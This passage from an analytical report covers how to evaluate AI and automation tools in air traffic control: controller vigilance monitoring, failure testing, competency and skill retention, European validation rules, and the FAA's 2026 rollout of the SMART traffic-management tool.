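The differences in the average index and in time at low vigilance were significant (p = 0.0023 and p = 0.002), but the rise in workload was not. Controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner in the adjusted run (p = 0.045), though the highlighting alone could have caused this, since it pointed out aircraft they had not looked at.

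As in the earlier trial by Aricò and colleagues, the researchers used the EEG index both to trigger the changes and to judge whether they worked. The index may also have measured something other than vigilance. To calibrate it, the researchers recorded 15 minutes of supervision and labelled the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low. They asked two questions about the traffic during the first five minutes and none later. The software may therefore have been trained to detect that a person is answering questions or has just sat down. Controllers who are clicking on aircraft and answering questions might score as vigilant even if they would not notice a missed conflict.

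The trial did not check whether they would. Di Flumeri and colleagues cite performance measures in the abstract to support their results, but write in the discussion that they could not measure performance because the controllers had nothing to do when the automation was in full control. They also acknowledge that they did not test automation that switched at random. The benefit may therefore come from giving controllers regular work, which does not require EEG.

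A monitor of attention can itself be wrong. In what appears to be the same experiment, Sebastiani and colleagues used EEG to tell high from low vigilance with an accuracy of up to 84%. A 45-minute run has nine five-minute periods. If the system classifies each correctly with a probability of 0.84, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong classification is

1 − 0.84⁹ ≈ 0.79

If the system wrongly classes a drowsy controller as alert, the level of automation stays high and nobody learns of the problem. If it wrongly classes an alert controller as drowsy, it gives them extra work for no reason, possibly at a busy moment. Even when it correctly detects drowsiness, it hands back work just when the controller is least ready for it. The minute after each switch therefore deserves separate analysis.

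STRESS, another European project of the period, developed brain and body measures of controllers' stress, attention and workload for use in designing highly automated systems. These measures may be safer to use in design than in live control, because a wrong reading during a shift can change who is controlling the aircraft rather than just spoil some laboratory data.

### How to test a first failure

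Researchers can learn about *m* directly by making the tool fail in the simulator. For a conflict detector, they can script a pair like A and B and suppress the alert. They should choose a conflict that controllers almost always find without the tool, and include a disguised equivalent in the baseline run. Otherwise, a controller may miss the pair simply because it was hard to spot.

The failure should come late and unpredictably, after the controller has used the tool long enough to form habits. If it comes in the first ten minutes, most controllers will still be checking everything. The briefing should cover the tool's known limits, as normal training would, without revealing that the run contains a failure. Di Flumeri and colleagues likewise told participants the purpose of the experiment only afterwards.

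The first failure is the most informative, because a controller who has just seen the detector miss a pair of conflicting aircraft will probably check its output more carefully afterwards. A second failure therefore measures how a warned controller behaves. This is also useful to know, since controllers who use a tool daily will learn about its faults, but researchers should report it separately. They should also ask participants not to discuss the failure with colleagues who have yet to take part.

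Each controller can therefore supply only one first failure, however many hours the trial lasts. If twelve controllers take part and all of them catch the missed conflict, the upper limit on the probability of overlooking it, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

so controllers might still overlook more than one such conflict in five. Lowering the limit to 5% would take 59 controllers, all of them successful. Few trials of the kind described here have come close to that number, and extra runs with the same people do not help.

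The researchers should record detection time, recovery time and separation margin. Detection time runs from when a working detector would have given its alert until the controller notices the conflict. Eye tracking can narrow down when the controller notices, and a replay in the debriefing can help distinguish looking at the conflict from understanding it. Recovery time runs from when the controller notices the conflict until they give an instruction that resolves it. The separation margin is how close the aircraft come, measured by the horizontal and vertical distances at the same moment.

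Suppose the alert for A and B was due 15 minutes before A reaches the crossing point, and the controller notices the conflict with 8 minutes left, giving a detection time of 7 minutes. If B slows by 20 knots immediately, the closest approach will be 5.2 NM. If the controller takes a minute to work out what is happening before giving the same instruction, it will be 4.9 NM, and the pair will lose separation. A trial that recorded only the loss would not show whether late detection or slow recovery contributed more.

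Other failures need small changes to the test. When the tool gives wrong advice, researchers should record whether the controller accepts it and how long any correction takes. When the tool shuts down or hands back flights, the controller notices at once, so detection time matters less. Recovery ends when the controller has every returned flight under control and can correctly answer questions about the traffic.

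### A better average and a worse worst case

Suppose, with invented figures, that controllers face 20 conflicts like the one between A and B. Without a tool, they notice each one between 8 and 10 minutes before A reaches the crossing point, with an average of 9. With a detector, they notice 19 of them 12 minutes ahead. The detector misses the other one, and they notice it with 2 minutes left. The average with the tool is

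(19 × 12 + 2) / 20 = 11.5 minutes

which is 2.5 minutes better than before. Yet the shortest warning has fallen from 8 minutes to 2. Without the tool, the controllers could have resolved every conflict by slowing B by 20 knots. With the tool, the same instruction in the missed case would leave the aircraft only 3.8 NM apart.

The average is misleading because extra minutes are not equally valuable. Going from 9 minutes to 12 gives the controller more options in a conflict that was already easy to resolve, but going from 9 to 2 may cause a separation loss. Whether the tool is still worth having depends on how often it misses a conflict and how well later barriers, such as the short-term conflict alert, work when it does.

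Averages from real experiments can hide the same pattern. Rein and colleagues' data include an experiment by Rovira and Parasuraman with certified controllers and a conflict aid that found two-thirds of the conflicts and gave no false alarms. On average, the controllers performed 0.07 standard deviations better with the aid, which is close to no effect. If the aid improved performance by 0.5 standard deviations on the conflicts it found, it must have worsened performance by about 0.8 standard deviations on those it missed. The published average is equally consistent with the aid having no effect on either group of conflicts. Distinguishing these possibilities requires separate results for each group.

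## What the measurements show about controller competency

Managers who adopt a tool also need to know whether each controller can do the job. Trials that compare two ways of working do not test this, but people can easily mistake a good result with a tool for evidence that the controller is competent or has become more competent.

### What licensing rules mean by competency

ICAO's *Manual on Air Traffic Controller Competency-based Training and Assessment* (2016) contains two definitions of competency. The glossary gives the familiar definition, which is skills, knowledge and attitudes that meet a set standard. The main text defines competency as a consistent dimension of human performance "used to reliably predict successful performance on the job". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2143* (2025) puts nearly the same wording into EU law, with effect from 1 January 2029. It amends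 *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/340* (2015), whose introduction states that a licence demonstrates a controller's competence.

Under the newer wording, calling a controller competent is a prediction about future shifts, including ones with problems the controller has never met. That goes beyond reporting that a past run had no separation loss. ICAO gives the example of a trainee who lines up arriving aircraft in a good sequence. The instructor cannot tell whether the trainee planned it or reacted to events and got lucky. It is reasonable to rule out luck only when the trainee does it repeatedly.

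Workload is separate from competency. A controller who finds the same hour of work harder than a colleague does may have less spare capacity, but both are competent if they meet the standard.

A competency standard also includes conditions, such as which tools are available. In ICAO's example for a radar unit, the trainee has to handle traffic up to the sector's maximum, in all weather and without help from the instructor, while using all the tools in the unit's operations manual. If that manual includes a conflict detector, the assessment covers the controller working with the detector. The definition leaves open whether the same person could manage without it.

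EU guidance deals with a similar question about radar. According to EASA's *ATCO.B.001 Student air traffic controller licence*, radar controllers should be trained in fallback measures for equipment failure, but do not need the separate rating for controlling without surveillance just to apply them. If the unit plans to continue providing a full service without surveillance, its controllers should hold that rating and maintain it. By the same reasoning, the skill controllers need without an AI tool would depend on whether the unit plans to clear the sector or continue the service when the tool is unavailable.

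### How controllers qualify and stay qualified

Trainees begin with theory and simulator exercises. The first course at NATS lasts five months and includes about 30 exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Trainees then learn a particular type of control, such as area control with radar, and finally handle live traffic at their future unit under an instructor. If they pass, they receive a unit endorsement, the entry in the licence that lists the sectors they may work.

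ICAO's manual includes an example of how an en route unit might decide whether a trainee is competent. The trainee completes at least 30 practice assessments, passes written examinations and then has to be judged competent in at least six of ten consecutive formal assessments. An oral examination follows, covering at least one unusual situation.

Requiring trainees to meet the standard in at least six of ten sessions separates weak from good trainees much better than a single session does. If a weak trainee meets the standard in 30% of sessions and a good one in 80%, and sessions are independent, a single assessment would pass them at those rates. The six-in-ten rule lowers the weak trainee's chance of passing to about 5% and raises the good trainee's to 97%. A trial in which each controller works only one or two runs with a tool is far less able to tell controllers apart.

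In the EU, a unit endorsement is valid for at most three years. According to EASA, to keep it a controller must work a minimum number of hours, take refresher training and pass an assessment in the three months before it expires. The provider sets the minimum hours and the maximum continuous absence, which may not exceed 90 days. Assessors judge practical skill in live traffic, either by observing the controller's normal work over a period or by sitting alongside for a dedicated assessment. They use simulators and oral questions for emergencies and other situations that may not arise while they watch. A controller who fails should not work under that endorsement until they pass.

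These rules were not written with autonomous tools in mind. Under the hours requirement, an hour in which software resolved every conflict counts the same as an hour in which the controller did. If the tool is part of normal operations, an assessor observing them will see the controller working with it.

### From a good run to a competent controller

A good run with an AI tool is evidence that the controller can do the job only if four things are true:

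- the run is a fair sample of the job
- the result is due to the controller
- the controller would also do well without the tool, as far as the unit's fallback plans require it
- the performance will last

Most simulator runs sample only a narrow part of a controller's work. Under European guidance, assessments at units with seasonal traffic should reflect the busier and more complex periods, but traffic in the DLR single-controller exercise went no higher than 80% of declared capacity. Runs can also leave out whole areas of competency. Each of the DLR exercise's runs with the tool had less than a minute of radio calls, too little to judge whether a controller communicates clearly under pressure, and De Rooij's experiments had no radio calls.

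When a tool shares the work, it is also hard to tell how much of the result is due to the controller. Suppose, with invented figures, that one controller finds 90% of conflicts unaided and another finds 60%. Both then work with a detector that finds 95%, and its misses are independent of theirs. With the detector, the first controller catches 99.5% of conflicts and the second catches 98%. In a run with 20 scripted conflicts, the two controllers would miss an average of two and eight without the detector, a difference any instructor would notice. With it, they would miss an average of 0.1 and 0.4, and there is a 60% chance that neither would miss any.

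A good tool can therefore make a weak controller look strong. The tool is meant to compensate for human lapses, but the score then measures the controller and the detector together, so the better the detector is, the less we can learn from the score about the controller.

### Maastricht controllers on unfamiliar sectors

*Competent, Not Necessarily Confident* comes closer than most studies to addressing how far competency extends beyond the conditions in which a controller acquired it. Hagl, Hunger and colleagues (2026) asked controllers at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre to work sectors for which they held no endorsement. The software advises supervisors on staffing and does not help anyone control traffic. It compares the demands of a sector over a given period with an index of each controller's experience, then labels the controller "able" or "not able" to work there.

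Seventeen controllers completed five simulator runs of about 40 minutes. Two runs were on sectors the controllers were endorsed for, and three were on other sectors, some labelled "able" and some "not able". The scenarios included bad weather, military activity and emergencies. After each run, the controllers rated statements about their workload and performance from 1 to 6, and their situational awareness on the SASHA questionnaire from 0 to 6.

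| Average rating | Endorsed | Not endorsed, "able" | Not endorsed, "not able" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to engage mental resources strongly | 2.79 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Could have kept going for a normal work period | 5.71 | 4.37 | 4.32 |
| Situational awareness | 5.54 | 4.39 | 4.08 |
| Worked safely | 5.68 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| Worked expeditiously | 5.50 | 4.25 | 4.00 |

Controllers felt clearly worse off on the unfamiliar sectors, although their heart rate variability, the study's measure of stress, did not change significantly. Hagl and colleagues report no safety events attributable to the controllers in any run. The 51 runs on unfamiliar sectors totalled 34 hours. By the same calculation as for the 40-hour trial, 34 hours without an event is compatible with a true rate of up to one event every 11 hours. The results suggest that experienced controllers' performance does not break down when they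 move to a similar sector, but 34 hours is too short to reveal much about rare failures.

The paper treats the favourable half of each scale as acceptable and concludes that all three conditions stayed within it. That cannot be right for the item on mental resources, because the average is below the scale's midpoint of 3.5 for the endorsed and "able" sectors and above it for the "not able" ones.

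The staffing software did not do well as a measure of competency, because the "able" and "not able" sectors did not differ significantly on any of the ratings. Hagl and colleagues suggest that its settings, which they had not yet calibrated, were too conservative. Another possible reason is that the index reflects what controllers have handled, such as varied traffic or military activity, more than how well they handled it. If competency is supposed to predict success on the job, there has to be evidence that the controllers an index rates lower do worse.

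Some controllers expected to feel less confident on sectors they did not know, especially when something unexpected happened, and one feared that spreading the work over more sectors would weaken everyone's expertise. Forty-minute runs cannot show whether that would happen, so the paper calls for studies over weeks and months.

The software's designers reasoned that if it always gave controllers slightly easier traffic than they had shown they could handle, their measured competency would gradually fall. They therefore added a margin that allows somewhat harder assignments. An AI tool that takes the difficult conflicts away from controllers could also gradually lower their measured competency.

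### Keeping separation and ensuring it

Instructors look for more than whether aircraft stayed apart. The clearest example is Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, in which instructors graded software by the standards of the NATS basic course. Carvell and colleagues tested two prototype agents that control a sector by themselves. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses optimisation to search for efficient routes. The study did not assess human controllers, and nobody used either agent as a tool.

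Each agent handled three half-hour exercises that its developers had not seen, taken from the course's final assessments. An instructor watched each run and graded safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", with a written justification. A separate assessor then considered the reports together and decided whether each area was satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark, but a candidate has to be satisfactory in every area to pass. A small isolated mistake will usually not fail a candidate, while a repeated flaw in technique may.

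In January 2025, Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, and Hawk was not satisfactory in any area. The developers used the instructors' comments to revise Hawk, for example by making it look for conflicts earlier. In August 2025, Hawk was satisfactory in every area except safety.

Neither agent lost separation. Both failed on safety because they did not always ensure separation the way NATS teaches, which also allows for aircraft that do not behave quite as expected.

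Suppose a flight at 34,000 feet wants to climb to 38,000, and another aircraft will cross its path at 36,000. The two will be less than 5 NM apart in three minutes. At 1,500 feet a minute, the climbing aircraft reaches 37,000 feet with a minute to spare, so a controller could clear it straight to 38,000. But if the pilot takes half a minute to begin and then climbs at only 1,000 feet a minute, the aircraft will be at 36,500 feet after three minutes, only 500 feet above the other, and separation will be lost. Controllers are taught to stop the climb at 35,000 feet first. If the radio then fails or the controller is busy elsewhere, the aircraft still pass with 1,000 feet between them.

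In a simulator where every aircraft climbs as predicted, both instructions produce a run with no separation losses, so both would get the same score from an automatic count. An instructor would mark the first one down because its success depended on the pilot and the aircraft doing exactly what the controller assumed.

Counting unsafe clearances and failures to ensure separation would give trials of AI tools a badly needed safety measure with enough events to compare. In one set of runs without a single separation loss, the assessor noted one unsafe clearance by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation. Those seven events in an hour and a half are much more informative about how an agent controls traffic than the absence of losses. Instructors could count the same failures in runs with and without a tool. If a tool encouraged controllers to accept tighter but more efficient solutions, failures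 to ensure separation might become more common even if the number of losses stayed the same.

### Whether instructors agree

Grades like these are useful only if they do not depend too much on who gives them. ICAO wants all assessors to reach the same conclusion about the same performance. To see how closely instructors agree, Carvell and colleagues used the project's simulator to replay recordings of real trainees and of the agents. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 half-hour scenarios.

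The average Spearman correlation between two instructors' rankings of the scenarios was 0.59, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Kendall's *W*, which measures agreement across the whole group of raters, was 0.64. When the researchers repeatedly shuffled the scores at random, agreement never came close to these values. Instructors were about as consistent when rating the agents as when rating the trainees.

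The two figures look like separate confirmations but carry nearly the same information. For *m* raters without tied scores, the average Spearman correlation follows directly from *W*:

(*mW* − 1) / (*m* − 1) = (7 × 0.64 − 1) / 6 = 0.58

A correlation of 0.59 means that instructors are clearly looking at something real, and also that any one of them gives a rather rough ranking. Averaging several helps. If *r* is the correlation between two instructors, a standard formula estimates the reliability of the average of *k* of them as

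*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

which gives 0.74 for two instructors, 0.81 for three and 0.91 for seven. The formula is only approximate for rankings, but it suggests that a trial should have at least three people grade every run. Even then, ranking is not the same as passing. Two instructors can put all 19 scenarios in the same order while one of them grades everything a step lower and fails people the other would pass.

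Researchers could use this method to test human controllers with AI tools. They would record runs with and without the tool, hide the tool's display in the replay, and have instructors grade both without knowing which is which. They would have to add communication and human factors, which Project Bluebird left out because its agents do not speak on the radio or get tired. They would also have to check that the replay is accurate. The Bluebird team compared replayed flights with the college's recordings and found average horizontal errors of about a quarter of a mile or less, small enough to leave nearly all the planned conflicts intact.

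A replay cannot show whether a decision came from the controller or the software, so an instructor may praise an early turn that the controller made only because the software proposed it. The grades would measure how well the controller and the tool work together, and would capture much more about this than separation losses do. Measuring what the controller can do alone still requires a run without the tool.

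### Better with the tool and worse without it

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a paper on people who check information with AI help, warns against assuming that strong performance with assistance leads to stronger independent performance later. Assisted performance can improve while independent performance declines, or the reverse.

Suppose a control room introduces a detector that flags 95% of conflicts (all figures here are invented). Researchers test the controllers at the start, after three months and after six, and record the share of conflicts they resolve in good time. Over the six months, the controllers get used to the alerts and respond to them better, but they get less practice at finding conflicts themselves. The example assumes, for simplicity, that controllers are as likely to find a conflict the detector misses as they would be to find any conflict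 without the detector.

| Conflicts resolved in good time | Start | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the detector flags | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| All conflicts, with the detector off | 90% | 83% | 75% |
| All conflicts, with the detector on | 93.8% | 96.3% | 97.8% |

The last figure in the bottom row is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 75%. The steady improvement in that row hides a fall of 15 percentage points in the controllers' unaided score. The fall barely affects the total because so few conflicts depend on the controllers' unaided performance.

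Comparing scores with and without the tool would also mislead. Switching the detector on improves the score by 3.8 points at the start and by 22.8 points, six times as much, after six months. But 15 points of that 19-point increase come from the controllers getting worse without it. Trials that recruit people who have already used a tool for months can therefore exaggerate its benefit. The fair comparison is with how the controllers performed before they had the tool.

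None of this proves that the control room made a mistake, since it resolves more conflicts than before as long as the detector works.

### Evidence on loss of skill

No published study appears to have followed controllers through months of work with an AI tool and then tested them without it. The available evidence comes from pilots, from doctors, and from controllers who had a break from practice.

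*Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* (Ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, 2022) tested five Dutch military controllers twice on a difficult approach scenario, two to four months apart. The instructor's scores averaged 7.0 out of 10 both times, but individual scores for handling complex traffic changed considerably. Three controllers scored lower the second time, one scored the same and one improved.

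The instructor who improved was in their sixties and had not handled such traffic for 18 months. They scored 5 in the first session and 7 in the second, with five training sessions in between. A less experienced instructor fell from 7 to 5. In the second session, that person also needed 31 instructions to guide an aircraft down by radar after a simulated equipment failure, about twice the average. Their score for this task stayed above the standard, so a pass-or-fail result would not have shown the extra effort.

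With five participants, ten Hove and colleagues sensibly reported only descriptive statistics. The break was also incomplete, since two participants kept working live traffic and four had extra training between the sessions. The study is most useful for its methods. Experienced people may regain a rusty skill quickly, which suggests measuring how much practice they need to return to standard as well as how far their scores have fallen.

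Pilots have worked with advanced automation for longer than controllers have. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier research in which pilots' cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations, had deteriorated significantly after four months without flying. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Casner and colleagues themselves found that automation left hand-flying skills largely intact but weakened pilots' ability to stay aware of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Almost all of a controller's skill is cognitive, so this is a reason for concern, though an autopilot and a conflict detector take over different tasks.

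The closest evidence about AI itself comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious areas on the video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before, and in 145 of 648 unassisted procedures (22.4%) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

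If the doctors did lose skill, three months was enough to lower their detection rate by about a fifth, even though they were still doing many procedures without help. A controller whose tool is always on would get less unaided practice than those doctors did.

But the study is weak evidence of lost skill. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, and critics have pointed out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. If staff preferred to use the AI on patients more likely to have adenomas, for example, the detection rate among the remaining patients would fall even if nobody's skill changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also objects that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they look for growths, and that neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly.

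The statistics share a problem with those from the DLR exercise. The published *p* of 0.0089 is what a simple test gives when it treats all 1,443 procedures as independent, but only 19 doctors performed them. If this clustering halved the effective sample size, *p* would be about 0.06. An analysis that adjusted for other factors still found a lower detection rate after the AI arrived, so the result is a warning worth taking seriously, but its numbers should not be applied to air traffic control. Prospective research can avoid some of these problems by fixing the measurements in advance, as Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have done in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

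### Testing controllers without the tool

A retention test would answer the question directly for controllers. Researchers would test a group before the tool is introduced, then test them again without it after perhaps three, six and twelve months of daily use, with different traffic of equal difficulty each time. The tests should take place in a simulator, because taking the tool away from controllers in live traffic could be unsafe if they have come to depend on it.

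A comparison group that keeps working without the tool is essential. Unaided scores can also fall because of a quiet winter or a change of instructor, or rise as people learn the test. If the tool group's average drops by 15 points and the comparison group's by 3, the tool probably accounts for about 12 points of the drop.

Such a study needs more people than most trials have had. If individual changes in score have a standard deviation of 8 points, researchers need about 40 controllers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the groups. The tests also give everyone some practice without the tool, so frequent testing could prevent part of the loss it is supposed to measure.

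That side effect may also be a remedy. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) suggests rotating controllers between roles and keeping up hands-on controlling where AI agents take over much of the work, and training controllers in how the agents work and their limits. It does not specify how much hands-on work would be enough. The 90-day limit on absence offers little guidance, because a controller who supervises software every day does not count as absent. A provider could start by recording how many conflicts each controller resolves per month without the tool's help, which the hours in the current rules do not show.

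## From simulator results to approval and daily use

How much a simulator result can justify depends on how finished the tool is. If a prototype does well with eight controllers, its developers have a reason to keep working on it. A provider about to put a tool into service needs to know that the final product works with its own systems, staff and traffic, and that controllers can cope when it stops working.

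### What each stage of validation asks for

European projects organise this work with the European Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM), which EUROCONTROL publishes. It divides the life of a new way of working into eight stages.

| Stage | Typical work | What a good result justifies |
|---|---|---|
| V0, need | Describe the problem | Looking for a solution |
| V1, scope | Workshops, models and mock-ups | Building a prototype |
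| V2, feasibility | Computer simulations and early runs with controllers | Developing the idea in detail |
| V3, pre-industrial development and integration | Realistic simulations and trials with live traffic | Asking a supplier for a product |
| V4, industrialisation | Building, testing and approving the product | Installing it |
| V5, deployment | Installation, training and switching over | Starting normal service |
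| V6, operations | Daily use and monitoring | Keeping or changing the tool |
| V7, decommissioning | Removing the tool | Closing the project |

Most of the method's guidance covers V1 to V3. SESAR projects also use technology readiness levels. Levels 2, 4 and 6 correspond roughly to the ends of V1, V2 and V3.

The Swedish workshop on digital assistants was V1 work, judging by its methods. The DLR single-controller exercise looks more like V2, because it used licensed controllers but also an unfamiliar sector and a data link faster than the real one. Its results support running a more demanding trial but are weak grounds for removing the planner from a real sector. A trial needs more than a realistic simulator to count as V3. In Madrid, a human played the AI, so the most important part of the system did not yet exist.

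Trial results can also become outdated when the tool changes. Suppose a developer retrains a conflict detector after V2, and its hit rate rises from 95% to 97%. If the old version missed aircraft on unusual routes and the new one misses climbing aircraft, controllers who learned where to double-check the old version will now look in the wrong places. The new version needs its own trial with controllers, even though its hit rate is higher.

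### SESAR's human performance assessment

SESAR projects also have to assess what a change means for the people who work with it. The assessors gather evidence for four claims:

- the controller's role suits human abilities and limits
- the equipment supports the controller's tasks
- the team's structure and communication support those tasks
- the project has dealt with the transition, including training, staffing and acceptance

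Project teams begin by describing what will change and for whom. Then they list the problems this could cause, test and improve the design, and decide whether the evidence is good enough to move to the next stage. At stage V1, it may be enough to list overreliance as a problem and plan a test. By V3, the team should have made the tool fail during tests with controllers who resemble its future users.

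Keeping the claims separate prevents a good result on one from hiding a bad result on another. At DLR, for example, large height errors rose slightly when one controller worked without a planner. This result belongs under the third claim, and a low workload rating does not offset it.

### European rules

EASA sorts AI by how much authority the human keeps. The examples here show roughly where air traffic control tools would fall.

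| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The software presents information | Transcribing a radio call |
| 1B | The software supports a decision | Suggesting a heading |
| 2A, cooperation | The software does assigned tasks, and the user keeps full authority | Handling routine flights that the controller can take back |
| 2B, collaboration | Both work towards a shared goal and can renegotiate who does what | Proposing a new division of flights as traffic builds |
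| 3A | The software decides and acts, and a human can step in only in limited cases | Separating all flights and alerting a supervisor to exceptions |
| 3B | The software decides and acts without human supervision | Separating all flights alone |

EASA's 2024 guidance covers machine learning at levels 1 and 2. Under this guidance, explanations should be relevant, reliable, timely and no more detailed than the user needs. For teaming, the software should help the user build an accurate picture of the situation and should request a cross-check where procedures call for one. In an abnormal situation, it should present its diagnosis, proposed solution and the likely consequences.

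The guidance sets no maximum score on the NASA-TLX or ISA. This is sensible because scores from different trials are hard to compare, but it leaves developers to justify what counts as acceptable workload. That is difficult when results conflict. For example, the ENAC heat map met some of the aims for explanation and lowered an EEG measure of workload, but the experts preferred the advice without it.

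In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI, and accepted comments until February 2026. The proposal sets out general specifications for data-driven AI at levels 1 and 2. EASA planned a second proposal to apply them to particular fields of aviation.

This approach excludes software that follows fixed rules, including the automation in de Rooij's experiments. But a controller who hands half the flights to fixed-rule software can lose track of them as easily as with machine-learning software, so for human factors, the software's function matters more than whether it uses machine learning.

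The EU AI Act affects air traffic control mostly indirectly, through an amendment to the EU's basic aviation regulation. When the Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight, accuracy and record-keeping. Those requirements do not apply directly to air traffic control equipment.

When providers change their systems, with or without AI, Regulation (EU) 2017/373 already requires them to identify hazards, set safety criteria, analyse the risk and check that the change meets the criteria. They must also specify how they will monitor the service afterwards. A simulator trial can support parts of this safety assessment, such as how quickly controllers recover from a failure, but it cannot replace it.

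### US requirements

The FAA's *Human Factors Design Standard* contains detailed rules for displays, alarms and automation, and the agency's acquisition policy calls for human factors work throughout a programme. The FAA normally makes a formal in-service decision before a new system enters service. Its safety management system also calls for a signed record of the hazards and how staff will control them.

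White House memorandum M-25-21 adds requirements for AI that federal agencies use. According to a letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), the memorandum classes AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact. Agencies must test such AI before deployment, train its operators and carry out an impact assessment with independent review. An agency that decides a system is not high-impact, or waives a requirement, must put that decision in writing.

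These requirements became a political issue in autumn 2026, when the FAA introduced an AI tool and critics asked which of these steps it had completed.

### SMART, from Washington to the whole country

The tool is called SMART, for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. It combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion hours or days ahead. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced in June that Air Space Intelligence would supply it (*MODERN SKIES*, 2026).

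SMART's main users are FAA specialists in Washington, not controllers. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, reports that these specialists analyse its output and send scheduling recommendations to the national Command Center in Virginia. The Command Center passes the recommendations to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to act on them and controllers still separate the aircraft.

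Officials had earlier described a system closer to a controller's tool. In April, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said a controller would get a notice to adjust a flight's path up to two hours before a conflict, according to AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies*. A simulation of that version would have tested whether controllers notice and act on early warnings, but it would have provided little evidence about managers reviewing schedules the day before.

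The plans for introducing SMART changed too. In June, the FAA intended to begin with en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, as Flying reported. It planned to expand as it validated the process, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*. In September, TechSpot's *Air traffic control assisted by AI could arrive* reported that the developer aimed to roll SMART out over one to two years. The FAA started on 21 September in the airspace around Washington's three main airports, and on 10 November it announced an expansion to all 22 en route centres.

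No published trial appears to compare controllers' work with and without SMART. The FAA promises better situational awareness for controllers in its fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, but gives no test results. The developer has experience with an earlier product, Flyways AI, which helps dispatchers at Alaska Airlines choose routes (OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026)). But those dispatchers plan one airline's flights, while SMART's users must balance every airline's traffic across many sectors.

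On launch day, Representative Don Beyer, whose district includes Reagan National Airport, called for the FAA to suspend SMART. He said he had learned that controllers had neither helped design it nor received training on it (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA*, 2026). He wanted feedback from controllers and independently verified stress tests first. The FAA replied that it was using SMART in a limited mode and that staff reviewed every recommendation (Belmore, *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*, 2026).

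The controllers' union sounded less alarmed. Its president, Nick Daniels, described SMART as a tool for planning ahead, with humans still separating the aircraft. The developer's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, explained the software to NPR in response to public anxiety about AI (Rose, 2026, *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*). Graham reported that by early October Beyer said a good conversation with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford had eased some of his worries.

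In their letter of 9 October, more than two dozen other lawmakers asked whether the FAA had made an in-service decision and completed a safety assessment. They had heard that frontline staff received a few days' notice of the launch, or none. They also asked how the FAA would judge the 90-day evaluation that they understood would come before any national rollout. The national rollout came after 50 days, and the FAA did not address their questions about testing and training in its announcement.

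Twenty-four House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they still had no substantive information proving that the FAA had properly validated SMART. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, reports that they asked for an answer by 30 November and raised concerns about possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout. They also mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause of the telecommunications failure behind the ground stop because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

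The FAA's published results are about efficiency. The agency says that SMART helped to reroute 180 flights between the launch and 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That adds up to 30 hours of flying time, from fewer than four reroutes a day. The figures do not show what dispatchers and traffic managers would have done without SMART, or whether other flights lost time. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a problem for a controller, the rule used for the scripted conflicts means that the true rate of such problems could be as high as one in 60.

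Controllers and several later barriers still stand between a bad SMART recommendation and a collision, so Beyer's description of SMART as a system that "holds Americans' lives in its hands" overstates its direct role. But a planning tool can change a controller's workload without appearing on the controller's screen. Suppose two neighbouring sectors have twelve aircraft each, and a plan moves two flights from one to the other. The first sector now has 45 pairs of aircraft that could conflict instead of 66, which makes its controller's job easier, while the second has 91, an increase of 38%. A trial of SMART should therefore measure workload in the sectors that receive rerouted flights as well as in those that lose them.

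Human review is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Staff can check four reroutes a day carefully, but a national system may produce many more, especially in bad weather, when managers have the least time. The Washington period probably provided little evidence of how well managers will review recommendations in those conditions.

### Running beside live traffic

A shadow-mode trial lets a provider learn a lot about a tool before anybody acts on its output. The tool receives live data, but its output goes only to a log or to a controller at a spare position, so it cannot affect the traffic.

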